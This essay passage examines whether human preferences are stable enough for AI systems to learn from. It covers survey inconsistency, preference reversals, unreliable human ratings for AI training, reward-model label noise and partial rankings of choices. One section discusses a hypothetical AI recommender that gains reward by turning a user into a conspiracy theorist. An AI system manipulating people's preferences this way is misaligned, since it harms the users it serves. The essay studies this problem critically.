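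The political scientist Christopher Achen, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), blamed the questions instead. Once he allowed for their vagueness, nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data disappeared. For example, a woman who wants public housing but private power companies could answer the Michigan question either way, depending on which she thought of first. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Theory of Survey Response*, describe other scholars who hold that people have stable "true attitudes" and that their answers vary randomly around these attitudes. Surveys with three or more rounds suggest that almost all the instability is random rather than lasting change, but this doesn't settle the dispute because both camps expect random variation. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability?* continues the debate over whether the fault lies with citizens who have no preferences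 or with researchers who write poor questions.

If Achen is right, averaging several of a person's answers gives a better measure of their opinion than any single answer. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder argued in 2008 that averaging reveals stable opinions on broad issues. But the average is meaningless if Converse is right, even though it looks just as tidy. The answers of someone who answers at random average out near the middle of the scale, where an observer could easily mistake the result for a moderate view.

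### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Random answers are only part of the problem. People also change their answers in a predictable direction when somebody asks in a different way. Consider two bets:

- **The safe bet** offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. On average it pays 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95.
- **The long shot** offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average it pays 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

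In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 173 students to choose one bet from this pair and one from each of several similar pairs. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students asked more for the long shot, although someone who would rather play the safe bet should presumably want at least as much money for it. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

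Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to explain this with a model in which each person has one true preference and sometimes misreports it through carelessness, but no error rates could produce the results. They think that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough for the risk, so the $16 prize raises the price they name for the long shot. People who are choosing have no such starting point and focus more on the odds.

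Those bets were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with 14 students who received careful instructions and played for money. Eleven still reversed at least once. One student, whose interview the researchers transcribed, had three times chosen a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. When he priced each bet three times, he asked 400 points for the safer bet every time, and 500, 650 and then 550 for the long shot. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his answers. He consistently ranked the safer bet higher when choosing and the long shot higher when pricing, so repeating either question alone would not have revealed the contradiction.

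The experimenters then tried to talk 11 of the students out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after hearing how someone could exploit them. An experimenter could, for example, sell the student above the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he would rather play, and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer. The last two refused and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. The nine who changed may have corrected a mistake, as Savage did with Allais's gambles. But the interviewer had become increasingly directive with anyone who resisted, so some of them may just have wanted to end the conversation.

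### The ratings that train AI systems

Psychologists concluded from experiments like these that people often have no complete ranking in advance, and instead construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to the human ratings that developers use to train AI models. They divide ratings into four types, which they illustrate with people who rated the same exchange differently on separate occasions. The examples come from PRISM, a dataset of AI answers rated on a 100-point scale.

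| Type of rating | What lies behind it | What was rated | Ratings by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | A reply of "Hi there!" to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | Whichever consideration came to mind | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | A misreading of the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 |
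| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet firm | An AI's agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether a preference is genuine. The person should give similar answers when asked at different times, in different words or in a different order, and when asked different questions about the same value. Existing datasets allow only some of these tests, because developers rarely ask anyone to rate the same thing twice.

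In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated, and in 136 of them (20%) the ratings were at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, the ratings differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs (36%). They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of her pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20% unless a few very consistent raters supplied most of the pairs.

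Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given clearly different ratings to exactly the same exchange. They counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference. They had picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the counts don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. Differing numbers alone don't show which type a case is, so they assigned the types largely by judging whether the content gave anyone a reason to care. That judgement is safe for "Hello" but less so for Kanye, since a rater might have changed her mind between the two ratings about whether a neutral answer is fair or evasive.

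The tests of wording also rely on an observer's judgement, because someone has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. One rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, but gave zero to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's output while suppressing its automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the requests as equivalent. The rater may have taken the second for an engineering problem, although zero would still be a strange score. Across the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, people's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%.

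Inconsistent raters also tended to be more lenient. The more inconsistent half of the PluriHarms group gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the other half. Part of this gap may be arithmetical, since a rater who scores nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who filters raters this way therefore gets a stricter AI system as well as cleaner data. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves the trained models.

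Some shifts in ratings are reasonable. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that people rate an AI agent's behaviour differently after researchers influence their beliefs about how capable it is. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who trusts the car may prefer the cliff road, and one who doesn't may prefer the inland road. If the same rater gives both answers on different days, her opinion of the car has changed, but she still wants to arrive quickly and safely.

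### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone reverses their choices. Fifty people each read a series of questions with two AI answers, picked the better answer and then explained why. Four times per person, the page asking for the explanation showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none.

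Many participants explained choices they had not made. One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant picked an answer about the planet Venus, and was then shown the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, as if it were their choice. The participant praised the wrong answer's "specific and accurate information".

The participants could not see the two answers side by side when they wrote their explanations, and they had no particular reason to remember either. Some may have noticed a swap without objecting, since 40% showed some sign of awareness. Missing a swap also doesn't show that the original choice was random. A diner may have good reasons for ordering soup and still eat a salad brought by mistake without complaint. The experiment is better evidence that people can fluently explain choices they never made.

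This is a problem for the standard under which an inferred preference is correct if the person endorses it when shown it. Suppose an assistant tells the woman who watches videos in the evening that she really prefers them, and she agrees and explains why. She may agree partly because she was told. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swaps like these influenced people's later choices between faces and their voting intentions. The woman would probably be harder to mislead about her own evenings than about two unfamiliar texts. When experimenters reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals, but still accepted many.

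### Noise or a change of mind?

When someone changes her answer, an observer has to decide whether to ignore the change or follow it. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants made 60 comparisons per session, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the facts in a new order each time so that people wouldn't recognise them.

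On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient. Someone who answered a comparison ten times by tossing a coin would depart from their more common answer much more often, about 38% of the time. The 6% to 20% range comes from the 404 of the 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, so the public as a whole may be less consistent.

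To look for changes of mind, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, which estimated how much weight that person gave to each fact. They then checked how often the models from two sessions would pick the same patient, and corrected for chance:

stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 90% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, the stability is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Someone who occasionally slips but always weighs the facts in the same way should have unsteady answers and steady models. Keswani and colleagues divided people at the median on both measures:

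| Repeated answers | Models | People | How their decisions changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | They relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | They began with a more complicated approach, then also simplified it |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | They went on weighing many facts, with little change |
| Unsteady | Shifting | 153 | They went on weighing many facts, but changed the weights a great deal |

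These groups describe patterns of change but don't explain them. A participant who ends up looking only at the number of children may have worked out what she thinks matters, in which case an AI system should follow her later answers. She may also be tired of comparing patients, in which case it should follow her earlier ones. A participant whose weights keep shifting may be answering carelessly or considering each case on its merits. Some of the shifting may also be estimation error, since 60 answers are not many for estimating eight weights.

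Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why someone's preference changed, and should also collect people's reasons. That would probably help, but it may not be enough, since Wu's participants gave reasons too.

### Are words steadier than choices?

People's statements about their attitudes to risk are steadier than their choices, although economists have traditionally trusted choices more because statements have no consequences. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people who had answered more than once. They compared three kinds of measure by their reliability, which is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error.

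| Kind of measure | Example | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|
| What people say they are like | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 |
| How often people say they do risky things | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 |
| What people choose in a task | Picking between lotteries | 0.25 |

To find out which of two people is more cautious, and get the same answer next year, it is usually better to ask them than to watch them pick lotteries. The order of people on a lottery task can change even when each person's choices change little. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Carla pick the riskier lottery 4, 5 and 6 times out of 10, and that each number moves by one or two from one session to the next. Their order will often change. If they rate their own appetite for risk at 2, 5 and 9, the same movement will usually leave the order unchanged. According to *Can We Infer Inter-Individual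 Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?*, popular laboratory tasks are particularly prone to such reordering, because experimenters favour tasks in which everyone behaves alike.

Better tasks and analysis can narrow the gap. *Measuring time and risk preferences* reports high reliability for two choice tasks and finds that people's estimated preferences were "remarkably stable" over time. In *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment*, researchers estimated people's risk preferences by fitting a model to many choices, and the estimates from different visits correlated at about 0.55. An inference from many choices can thus be about as stable as a self-description.

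The questions about how often people do risky things concern their behaviour outside the laboratory, so the comparison is also not really between words and deeds. The answers can be very steady, with an average reliability of 0.91 for smoking. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that people answer such questions by remembering many occasions, whereas a laboratory task captures a few minutes. A man who calls himself cautious may have informally inferred this from his past choices, as an observer would from a long record of them.

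But the measures are only weakly correlated. The average correlation was 0.17 across all pairs and about 0.1 or less between different kinds of measure, so a measure of one kind accounts for roughly 1% or less of the variation in a measure of another. Bagaïni and colleagues found little sign that unreliability was the main cause. People may not have a single attitude to risk that all these measures reflect, in which case a man who calls himself cautious but picks risky lotteries need not be mistaken.

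### Learning from unsteady people

Instability is a reason to doubt inferred preferences as well as stated ones, because both usually come from the same people. Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict each participant's decisions about kidneys. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and weights were both unstable than for people whose answers and weights were both stable. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse with time after training.

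Wu took a standard set of human comparisons between AI answers, reversed some of the labels at random and trained reward models on the result. Developers use these models to train AI assistants. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a small model, while a larger one took 33%. Such damage is easy to miss, because with 10% of labels reversed, the usual measure of accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Since the reversals were artificial, the experiment doesn't show how much damage real raters do.

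At 50%, the labels contained no information about what anyone preferred, but the reward model still favoured longer answers. The correlation between score and length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 when the labels were intact. When Wu used the model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, the scores it gave its picks rose with the number of candidates, but the picks were no better than random. A developer who trusted the model's scores would conclude that people like long answers. That conclusion would seem plausible, because length also predicted the real ratings that Chen and colleagues studied.

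It also matters which answers are unsteady. Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing the clearest 30% did much less harm. People are probably least steady on the hard pairs, as Keswani's participants were when some facts favored one patient and some favored the other.

More data helps when errors are random. If a woman misreads one question in ten, her answers to fifty questions will show her view better than any single answer, and an observer could fairly say that the inferred preference is more accurate than her latest statement. More data doesn't remove a steady influence such as the one Lichtenstein and Slovic found. If the student with the two bets gave a thousand prices and made a thousand choices, we would only be more certain that he puts a higher price on the long shot but would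 rather play the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic warned that researchers should be suspicious of values inferred from either prices or choices.

### Steady and mistaken

A person can also give the same wrong answer every time. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, might ask for milk however the question was worded and whatever order the drinks were listed in. A household that misreads two electricity tariffs the same way each year will choose the more expensive one each year. Their answers would pass consistency tests because the false beliefs behind them don't change.

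Raters can answer consistently but interpret a question differently from the developer who asked it. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both could rate consistently and express genuine preferences, but a developer who pooled their ratings as judgements of one quality would misunderstand both. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the questions can't detect this, and recommend interviewing raters about what they think the words mean.

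Consistency is still useful evidence. Someone who rates the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 probably has no preference for an observer to infer, and Converse's coin tossers had no view on public housing that longer study could have revealed. But always favouring the steadier answer would sometimes count against people who changed their minds after thinking. Savage gave one answer when he first saw Allais's gambles and another after working through them, so a test that repeated the question would have counted him as inconsistent.

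## If preferences depend on context, does any ranking survive?

The student with the two bets chose one and put a higher price on the other. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of essays on how AI systems could learn what people value, Steiner argues that there is no single preference underneath such answers for one of them to misreport. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure that tracks what someone wants tends to stop doing so once somebody optimises for it. For example, when trainers rewarded dolphins for each piece of litter they brought out of a pool, the dolphins learned to hoard litter and tear it into smaller pieces.

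We can easily say what went wrong in the pool, because the trainers obviously wanted it clean. To say what went wrong when an AI system learns someone's values slightly wrong, we would need to compare what it learned with her true values, and Steiner denies that she has any. A person is a physical system, and before inferring what she wants, an observer must decide what counts as the person, which surroundings to study her in, how to get from physical facts to wants, what to do when the results conflict and how to extend them to new situations. Different decisions produce different preferences, and Steiner thinks that none of them is privileged. He thinks that even the exact state of a brain would leave room for several accounts of what its owner wants. This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which covered only behaviour and so left some hope that brain scans would settle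 the matter.

He asks, for instance, whether his own goal is to survive. He drives, although driving is dangerous. Perhaps he wants survival above all, and drives because everyone around him does and he has a poor feel for statistics. Or perhaps he judges the risk well enough and has a more complicated goal, in which survival competes with getting places. He has also done things like moving to a new city and making new friends, which in a sense made him a different person, so an observer would have to decide whether his wants before and after those changes count as the same person's.

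### What the sceptic has shown

A sceptic could draw any of three conclusions about the driver:

- No single account of how much he values survival is the correct one, though some accounts may be better than others.
- One account is correct, but nobody can find out which.
- No account is better than any other, including one on which he drives because he hopes to crash.

Steiner denies only that a single correct account exists. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last essay of the series, he says that an AI system can aim for any of the many sets of values that an observer could plausibly attribute to people, rather than one exact target. This advice makes sense only if some accounts are better than others.

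A reader called adamShimi objected that Steiner's argument doesn't establish even this much. Describing a man by his beliefs and desires is a way of modelling him, and adamShimi found it boring to claim that no such model predicts him perfectly, since that is uncontroversial. He thought it would be more interesting to claim that no set of beliefs and desires comes close to describing the man well. But the decisions on Steiner's list show only that a good description is hard to find or define, and one could still exist. Steiner replied that he was mostly attacking the naive assumption that people have a utility function that anyone could use to check an AI system's results, and he agreed that he needed to state his claim more clearly.

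adamShimi is right about the list, but a good description could exist without being the only one. If both accounts of the driver predict what he does and fit everything in his brain, both are good, and they still disagree about what he wants. Anyone who insists that one of them is true has to explain what makes it true, since nothing about the driver does. So Steiner's conclusion is plausible wherever such ties occur. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that they occur for behaviour. For brains, Steiner offers examples and no proof.

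In a later exchange, another critic argued that if there were no fact about what people want overall, there would be no fact about whether an AI system was aligned with them, and therefore no alignment problem. The critic also thought the theorem about behaviour left out other evidence, such as what evolution probably made people want. Steiner replied that evolution is informative only to someone who already knows what evolved creatures tend to want.

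The argument about alignment works against a sceptic who thinks all accounts are equally good, but not against Steiner. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but a man with no hair is bald. Similarly, an AI system that killed the driver would have gone against his wishes, since he wants to survive on both accounts. To call a system misaligned, we need some outcomes to rank below others on every reasonable account of what people want. A partial ranking, which orders some pairs of options and leaves others unordered, is enough for that.

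### Ranking only what a person never reverses

Economists have a rule for building a partial ranking out of inconsistent choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. In their notation:

*x* P\* *y* if the person does not choose *y* in any situation where both *x* and *y* are available

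The situations can differ in what Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions. These are features of the setting, such as the time of the decision or which option is the default, that may affect the choice but that the observer doesn't treat as part of the options.

To see how the rule works, suppose one student gave both median valuations of the coffee mug, $3.12 when choosing between the mug and money, and $7.12 when selling a mug she had already received. She ends up with a mug or money either way, so we can treat having received the mug first as an ancillary condition. As a chooser she takes the mug over any sum below $3.12, and as a seller she keeps it if offered less than $7.12. She therefore prefers the mug in both roles only when the sum is below $3.12, and the money in both roles only when it is above $7.12.

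| Sum on offer | As a chooser | As a seller | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Takes the mug | Keeps the mug | Mug above $2 |
| $5 | Takes the money | Keeps the mug | None |
| $10 | Takes the money | Sells the mug | $10 above mug |

Both of her answers support the inference that she prefers the mug to $2. But they conflict at $5, so an observer who infers that she *really* prefers the mug to $5, or $5 to the mug, is ignoring one of them.

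The gap in the middle doesn't mean that she is indifferent. The rule leaves the mug unranked against both $4 and $6. If she valued each sum exactly as much as the mug, she would value $4 and $6 equally, but she would presumably take $6 over $4 every time.

The rule also works for a woman whose preferences form a circle, so that she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The observer needs to know what she would pick from all three. Suppose it is A. Then A ranks above B, and B above C, but A and C are unranked, because she picks C when offered only those two and A when B is also available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule never produces a circle. If it did, every option in the circle would have another ranked above it, so a person offered all of them could not choose any, which is impossible because she has to choose one.

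They also prove that any rule that ranks more pairs will sometimes place another available option above the one the person chose. Neither of the student's prices counts as a mistake under their rule, whereas preference purification would have had to correct at least one.

Bernheim and Rangel manage this without assuming that she has a true preference. In their view, choices may deserve respect simply because they are choices. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, explains why it is so difficult to infer well-being from choices. A man might split a prize equally with his partner because he would feel guilty otherwise, but be happier if someone else gave him the whole prize. No choice of his could reveal this, because if he chose to be given the whole prize, he would be responsible for the result and feel guilty again. Bernheim concludes that economists can recover well-being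 from choices only by making assumptions that choices can't test. And if someone has no coherent objectives, no method can discover them.

In the same example, the rule ranks the equal split above taking everything because the man always chooses the equal split, even though he would be happier if he got everything through no fault of his own. An observer can use the rule to learn what he would choose, but that may differ from what would make his life go best. The observer also can't apply the rule to what he says without first deciding whether answering a question counts as making a choice.

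### Which contexts count

The size of the gap depends on which situations the observer includes, and including more can only widen it. If the student would ask $9 for her mug after seeing a large number on a screen, the unranked range grows from $3.12–$7.12 to $3.12–$9. So many features of a question can change people's answers that a thorough observer might end up with hardly any rankings. Bernheim and Rangel admit that if one counted every conceivable situation, choices might become "essentially useless" as a guide. They add that when people are only slightly inconsistent, their partial ranking comes close to an ordinary complete one. If a student valued the mug at $5.00 in one situation and $5.10 in another, the unranked range would be only ten cents wide.

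To keep the ranking useful, Bernheim and Rangel let the observer discard choices the person made while misunderstanding the options. American visitors to Britain are often injured because they look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Nobody infers that they wanted to step in front of a car. In another example, a man picks one option when he hears both described aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or he is blind, or a scan shows damage to the part of his brain that processes images, the observer should go by what he picked after hearing the descriptions. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a discarded choice that conflicts with what the person chooses when they understand the options. By this definition, a household has made a mistake if it misread two electricity tariffs and would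 switch once someone explained them.

That test doesn't help with the mug, because the student understood both questions. An economist could still discard one of her two prices as biased, but that would rely on the same normative assumption that purification required, this time as a view about which situations count.

Letting the person decide which of her own choices count doesn't resolve the conflict between them. The woman who plans to read and then watches videos might say that she trusts her afternoon self. But she would have to say so before the evening, when she was judging the videos from a distance, just as she was when she planned to read. Bernheim and Rangel treat a choice between choices as one more choice. Adding it to the record can create new conflicts but can't remove old ones, unless the observer has already decided that such choices carry special authority.

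An observer could go by what she usually chooses, but the result depends on how the observer counts. Nearly all the moments from which she could consider a given evening come before it, when she favours reading. But she may make nearly all her actual decisions on the sofa, where she favours videos. She might also think most clearly in the less common setting. Bernheim and Rangel also consider looking for choices that fit together, but any single choice is consistent with itself, so the observer must decide how many choices a pattern has to cover.

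A normative assumption enters even earlier, when the observer describes the options. Bernheim and Rangel would treat the label "default" as an ancillary condition, but they treat hunger as part of the outcome, so a Mars bar eaten when hungry is a different option from one eaten when full. If every detail of the setting belonged to the option, no option would appear twice and the observer would have nothing to compare. They suggest that a detail belongs to the option if it would still mean the same when somebody else chose. A car's color passes this test, but "chosen at the last minute by her" fails because it stops being true once a planner chooses for her. The test is sensible, but they acknowledge that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere and reach different conclusions.

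### Competent preferences

Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, a single exception in a situation that counts removes a ranking. Steiner is less strict, and calls a preference "competent" if attributing it to someone helps predict what they do across a wide range of situations. A man competently prefers two bananas to one if he takes two in the morning and at night, and still does after hearing propaganda against bananas. If his answer changes with the wording of the question or the order of the arguments, and the supposed preference explains nothing else about him, it is incompetent, even if he says he prefers two.

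Competence can therefore count against a stated preference, and it requires more than accurate prediction. A man who has only ever been given one banana at a time may competently prefer two, if wanting two explains how he has reacted to getting one. Competence also differs from importance, since someone may care deeply about a value he hasn't fully worked out, while his choices of fruit matter less to him but are perfectly predictable.

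Steiner suggests scoring a model of a person by how many bits of information it saves in prediction, minus the bits needed to write the model down. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanations, on which people always take what they want less, would score well. To rule them out, Steiner considers only "agent-shaped" models with recognisably human limitations. The limitations also keep a model from inferring that a person likes cancer because she hasn't cured it. Some sequence of physically possible movements would presumably lead her to a cure, and a model without human limitations would expect her to find it. But Steiner concedes that his definition of an agent-shaped model is "somewhat magical", meaning that it should be possible to write but he doesn't know how.

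Steiner would choose among the remaining models by asking how people want to be modelled. People who call some of their own behaviour an addiction, for example, don't want it treated as what they really want. Steiner likes both dancing and the taste of sugar. He thinks it obvious that he shouldn't give up dancing to stay at home eating sugar, although a model that added up his sensations from moment to moment might recommend it.

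An observer has to model a woman before he can find out how she wants to be modelled. Steiner acknowledges that this makes his method self-referential and that its result can depend on its starting point, but he finds this acceptable. It seems harmless when every sensible starting point leads to the same result. For example, a smoker who has tried five times to quit and calls her smoking an addiction would probably be found to want to quit whichever starting point the observer used. When the results differ, whoever picks the starting point determines which one the method gives.

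Whether true preferences exist can also affect what an assistant should do. Steiner imagines ten models of a person's taste in food. Nine of them give an unusual meal 2 out of 10, and the last gives it 1,000 out of 10. If one of the models were true and all were equally likely, the expected score would be (9 × 2 + 1,000) ÷ 10 = 101.8, and the assistant should serve the meal. Steiner thinks that none of them is true. He takes such wild disagreement as a sign that it doesn't make sense to talk about the person's preferences for that meal, so the assistant should stick to food on which the models roughly agree. A believer in true preferences might reach the same advice by distrusting any model that gives a meal 1,000 out of 10. A reader pointed out in a comment on the last essay that caution isn't always possible, because new technology can make every option unfamiliar.

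### Aiming at something other than preferences

If preferences are this hard to pin down, AI systems could aim at something else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so a system that aims at preferences is aiming at a by-product. The paper proposes that each AI system meet standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiates. A general-purpose assistant would try to live up to the ideal of a good assistant. The paper still allows systems to maximise an inferred reward in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost.

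They also reinterpret the ratings that developers use to train assistants. A rater who compares two answers is usually judging how well each one follows the instructions, and so whether it is good of its kind. She isn't reporting what would be best for her overall, or even what she would like to read. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts this reading and adds that developers fix the training signal when they collect the data, so the model keeps following it even as its users change. A negotiated standard would presumably become outdated too, unless the parties kept renegotiating it.

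A good assistant would still have to decide what to offer the woman who asked for long articles and watches short videos. The standard might tell it to follow explicit requests unless the user withdraws them. That would settle the matter, but only because the people who negotiated the standard had put her request above her history. The assistant would no longer have to make any claim about what she really wants. It could say that it follows requests because that was the agreement, and she could object to the agreement without having to prove that anyone was wrong about what she wants.

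Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that informed preferences work as a target when people change their minds only because they learn something. They are less useful when someone takes up a new way of life and comes to value different things, because neither the old preferences nor the new ones need be better informed. An AI system may also have caused the change itself. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by letting the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

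In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially values seeing one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at +100. If the system shows him three and adds up his reactions as they occur, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. Assuming that showing him nothing is worth 0, the system does better by converting him than by leaving him alone. The original Bob would value the same three at −300. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time implicitly add up reactions in this way.

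Most people will side with the original Bob, but they would approve of piano lessons for a boy who hates the first one and loves the rest, even though the numbers are the same. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story while keeping the mathematics can make the same influence look desirable, so the structure of the problem may not determine which preferences should count. Always siding with the original person could also do harm, since a therapy chatbot trained on what Charlie wanted at the start might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

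Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change. All of them either permit influence that seems undesirable or are too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious definitions, which resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule, accepts a course of action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and in many cases no other course of action would. A partial ranking that leaves the mug at $5 unranked does little harm, but an assistant has to do something whenever someone asks it a question.

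Influence can also undermine the partial ranking. As long as Bob never chooses conspiracy theories when something else is available, everything else ranks above them. Once the system has converted him, he chooses them over other things in some situations, and the ranking disappears. An observer could restore it by discarding the choices that the system brought about, but would then have to say which influences disqualify a choice, and presumably do so in a way that still counts the choices shaped by piano lessons.

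### Limits on how an AI system may change people

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) assumes that AI systems will change what people want, and asks how to govern the change. It cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. The experiment shows that a platform can affect its users without trying to persuade them of anything, though a shift in expressed emotion isn't quite a change in preferences. In the paper's framework, a system pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being subject to five constraints, which the paper calls meta-preferences, although the designer supplies them.

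| Constraint | What it requires of the system | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limit conflict among the person's urges, goals, identity and values | How much conflict to tolerate |
| Reflective endorsement | Leave her satisfied with how things went, by the preferences she has at the end | When the end is |
| Bounded influence | Change her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with a baseline | What the baseline is |
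| Epistemic integrity | Avoid worsening the factual errors behind her preferences | What counts as an error |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Protect her ability to shape her own future when her preferences are unclear | How to measure that ability |

The constraints work better together than alone. Reflective endorsement would permit Bob's conversion into a conspiracy theorist, because he is content as one by the end. Epistemic integrity would rule it out if the theories were false, and a tight enough limit on influence would rule it out even if they were true.

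The framework still needs a correct answer. The system estimates the person's "true experienced well-being", which combines how well her life goes objectively with how far it satisfies her preferences. Nobody can observe this directly, and because it includes preference satisfaction, somebody has to decide which of her changing preferences to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to represent preferences, how to measure changes in them and where to set the limits. They say that these decisions reflect normative commitments and that their five constraints are not the only possible ones.

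The choice of baseline matters most when a person's existing preferences are part of the problem. If the baseline is what would have happened without the system, a strict limit on influence that protects Bob from conspiracy theories also prevents an assistant from helping an addict to stop wanting a drug. Kanwal and Tran recognise this and say intervention may be necessary in such cases to preserve the person's agency. For teaching, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor instead. A designer could likewise compare an assistant for addicts with a good counsellor. That would let the addict's preferences change a great deal, but only because the designer had already judged the preferences a counsellor would encourage to be better than the addict's current ones.

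## Do people's choices or their words better convey what they want?

Studies that directly compare people's words with their choices seem to point to different answers about which to trust. In an experiment with lotteries, an AI agent that had seen people's past choices predicted their next ones better than an agent that had read their instructions. On social media, algorithms that learn from what people do have shown them political posts that they say they don't want. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers judged the evidence by different standards and observed people in very different states of mind.

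### Thirteen choices or a paragraph of instructions

A traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it. The economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang give this example in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, which tests whether choices convey preferences better than instructions do.

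Researchers asked 267 American adults to make 13 choices, each between two lotteries. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries on their behalf. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received the person's 13 choices, and another received only the instructions. Either agent's picks might determine a cash bonus, so people had a reason to write good instructions. Finally, each person chose from 13 new pairs without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with the agents' picks.

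The agent given people's choices matched 74% of their later decisions, and the agent given their instructions matched 71%, a difference of less than half a pair out of 13 pairs of lotteries. A model given no information about the person matched 65%, presumably because many people choose alike. The choices therefore improved on that baseline by nine percentage points, and the instructions by six.

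Two past choices were enough to match the instructions only when they came from difficult problems, or from problems designed to reveal inconsistencies like the one in Allais's gambles. Two choices from easy problems raised the match only to 68%, probably because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

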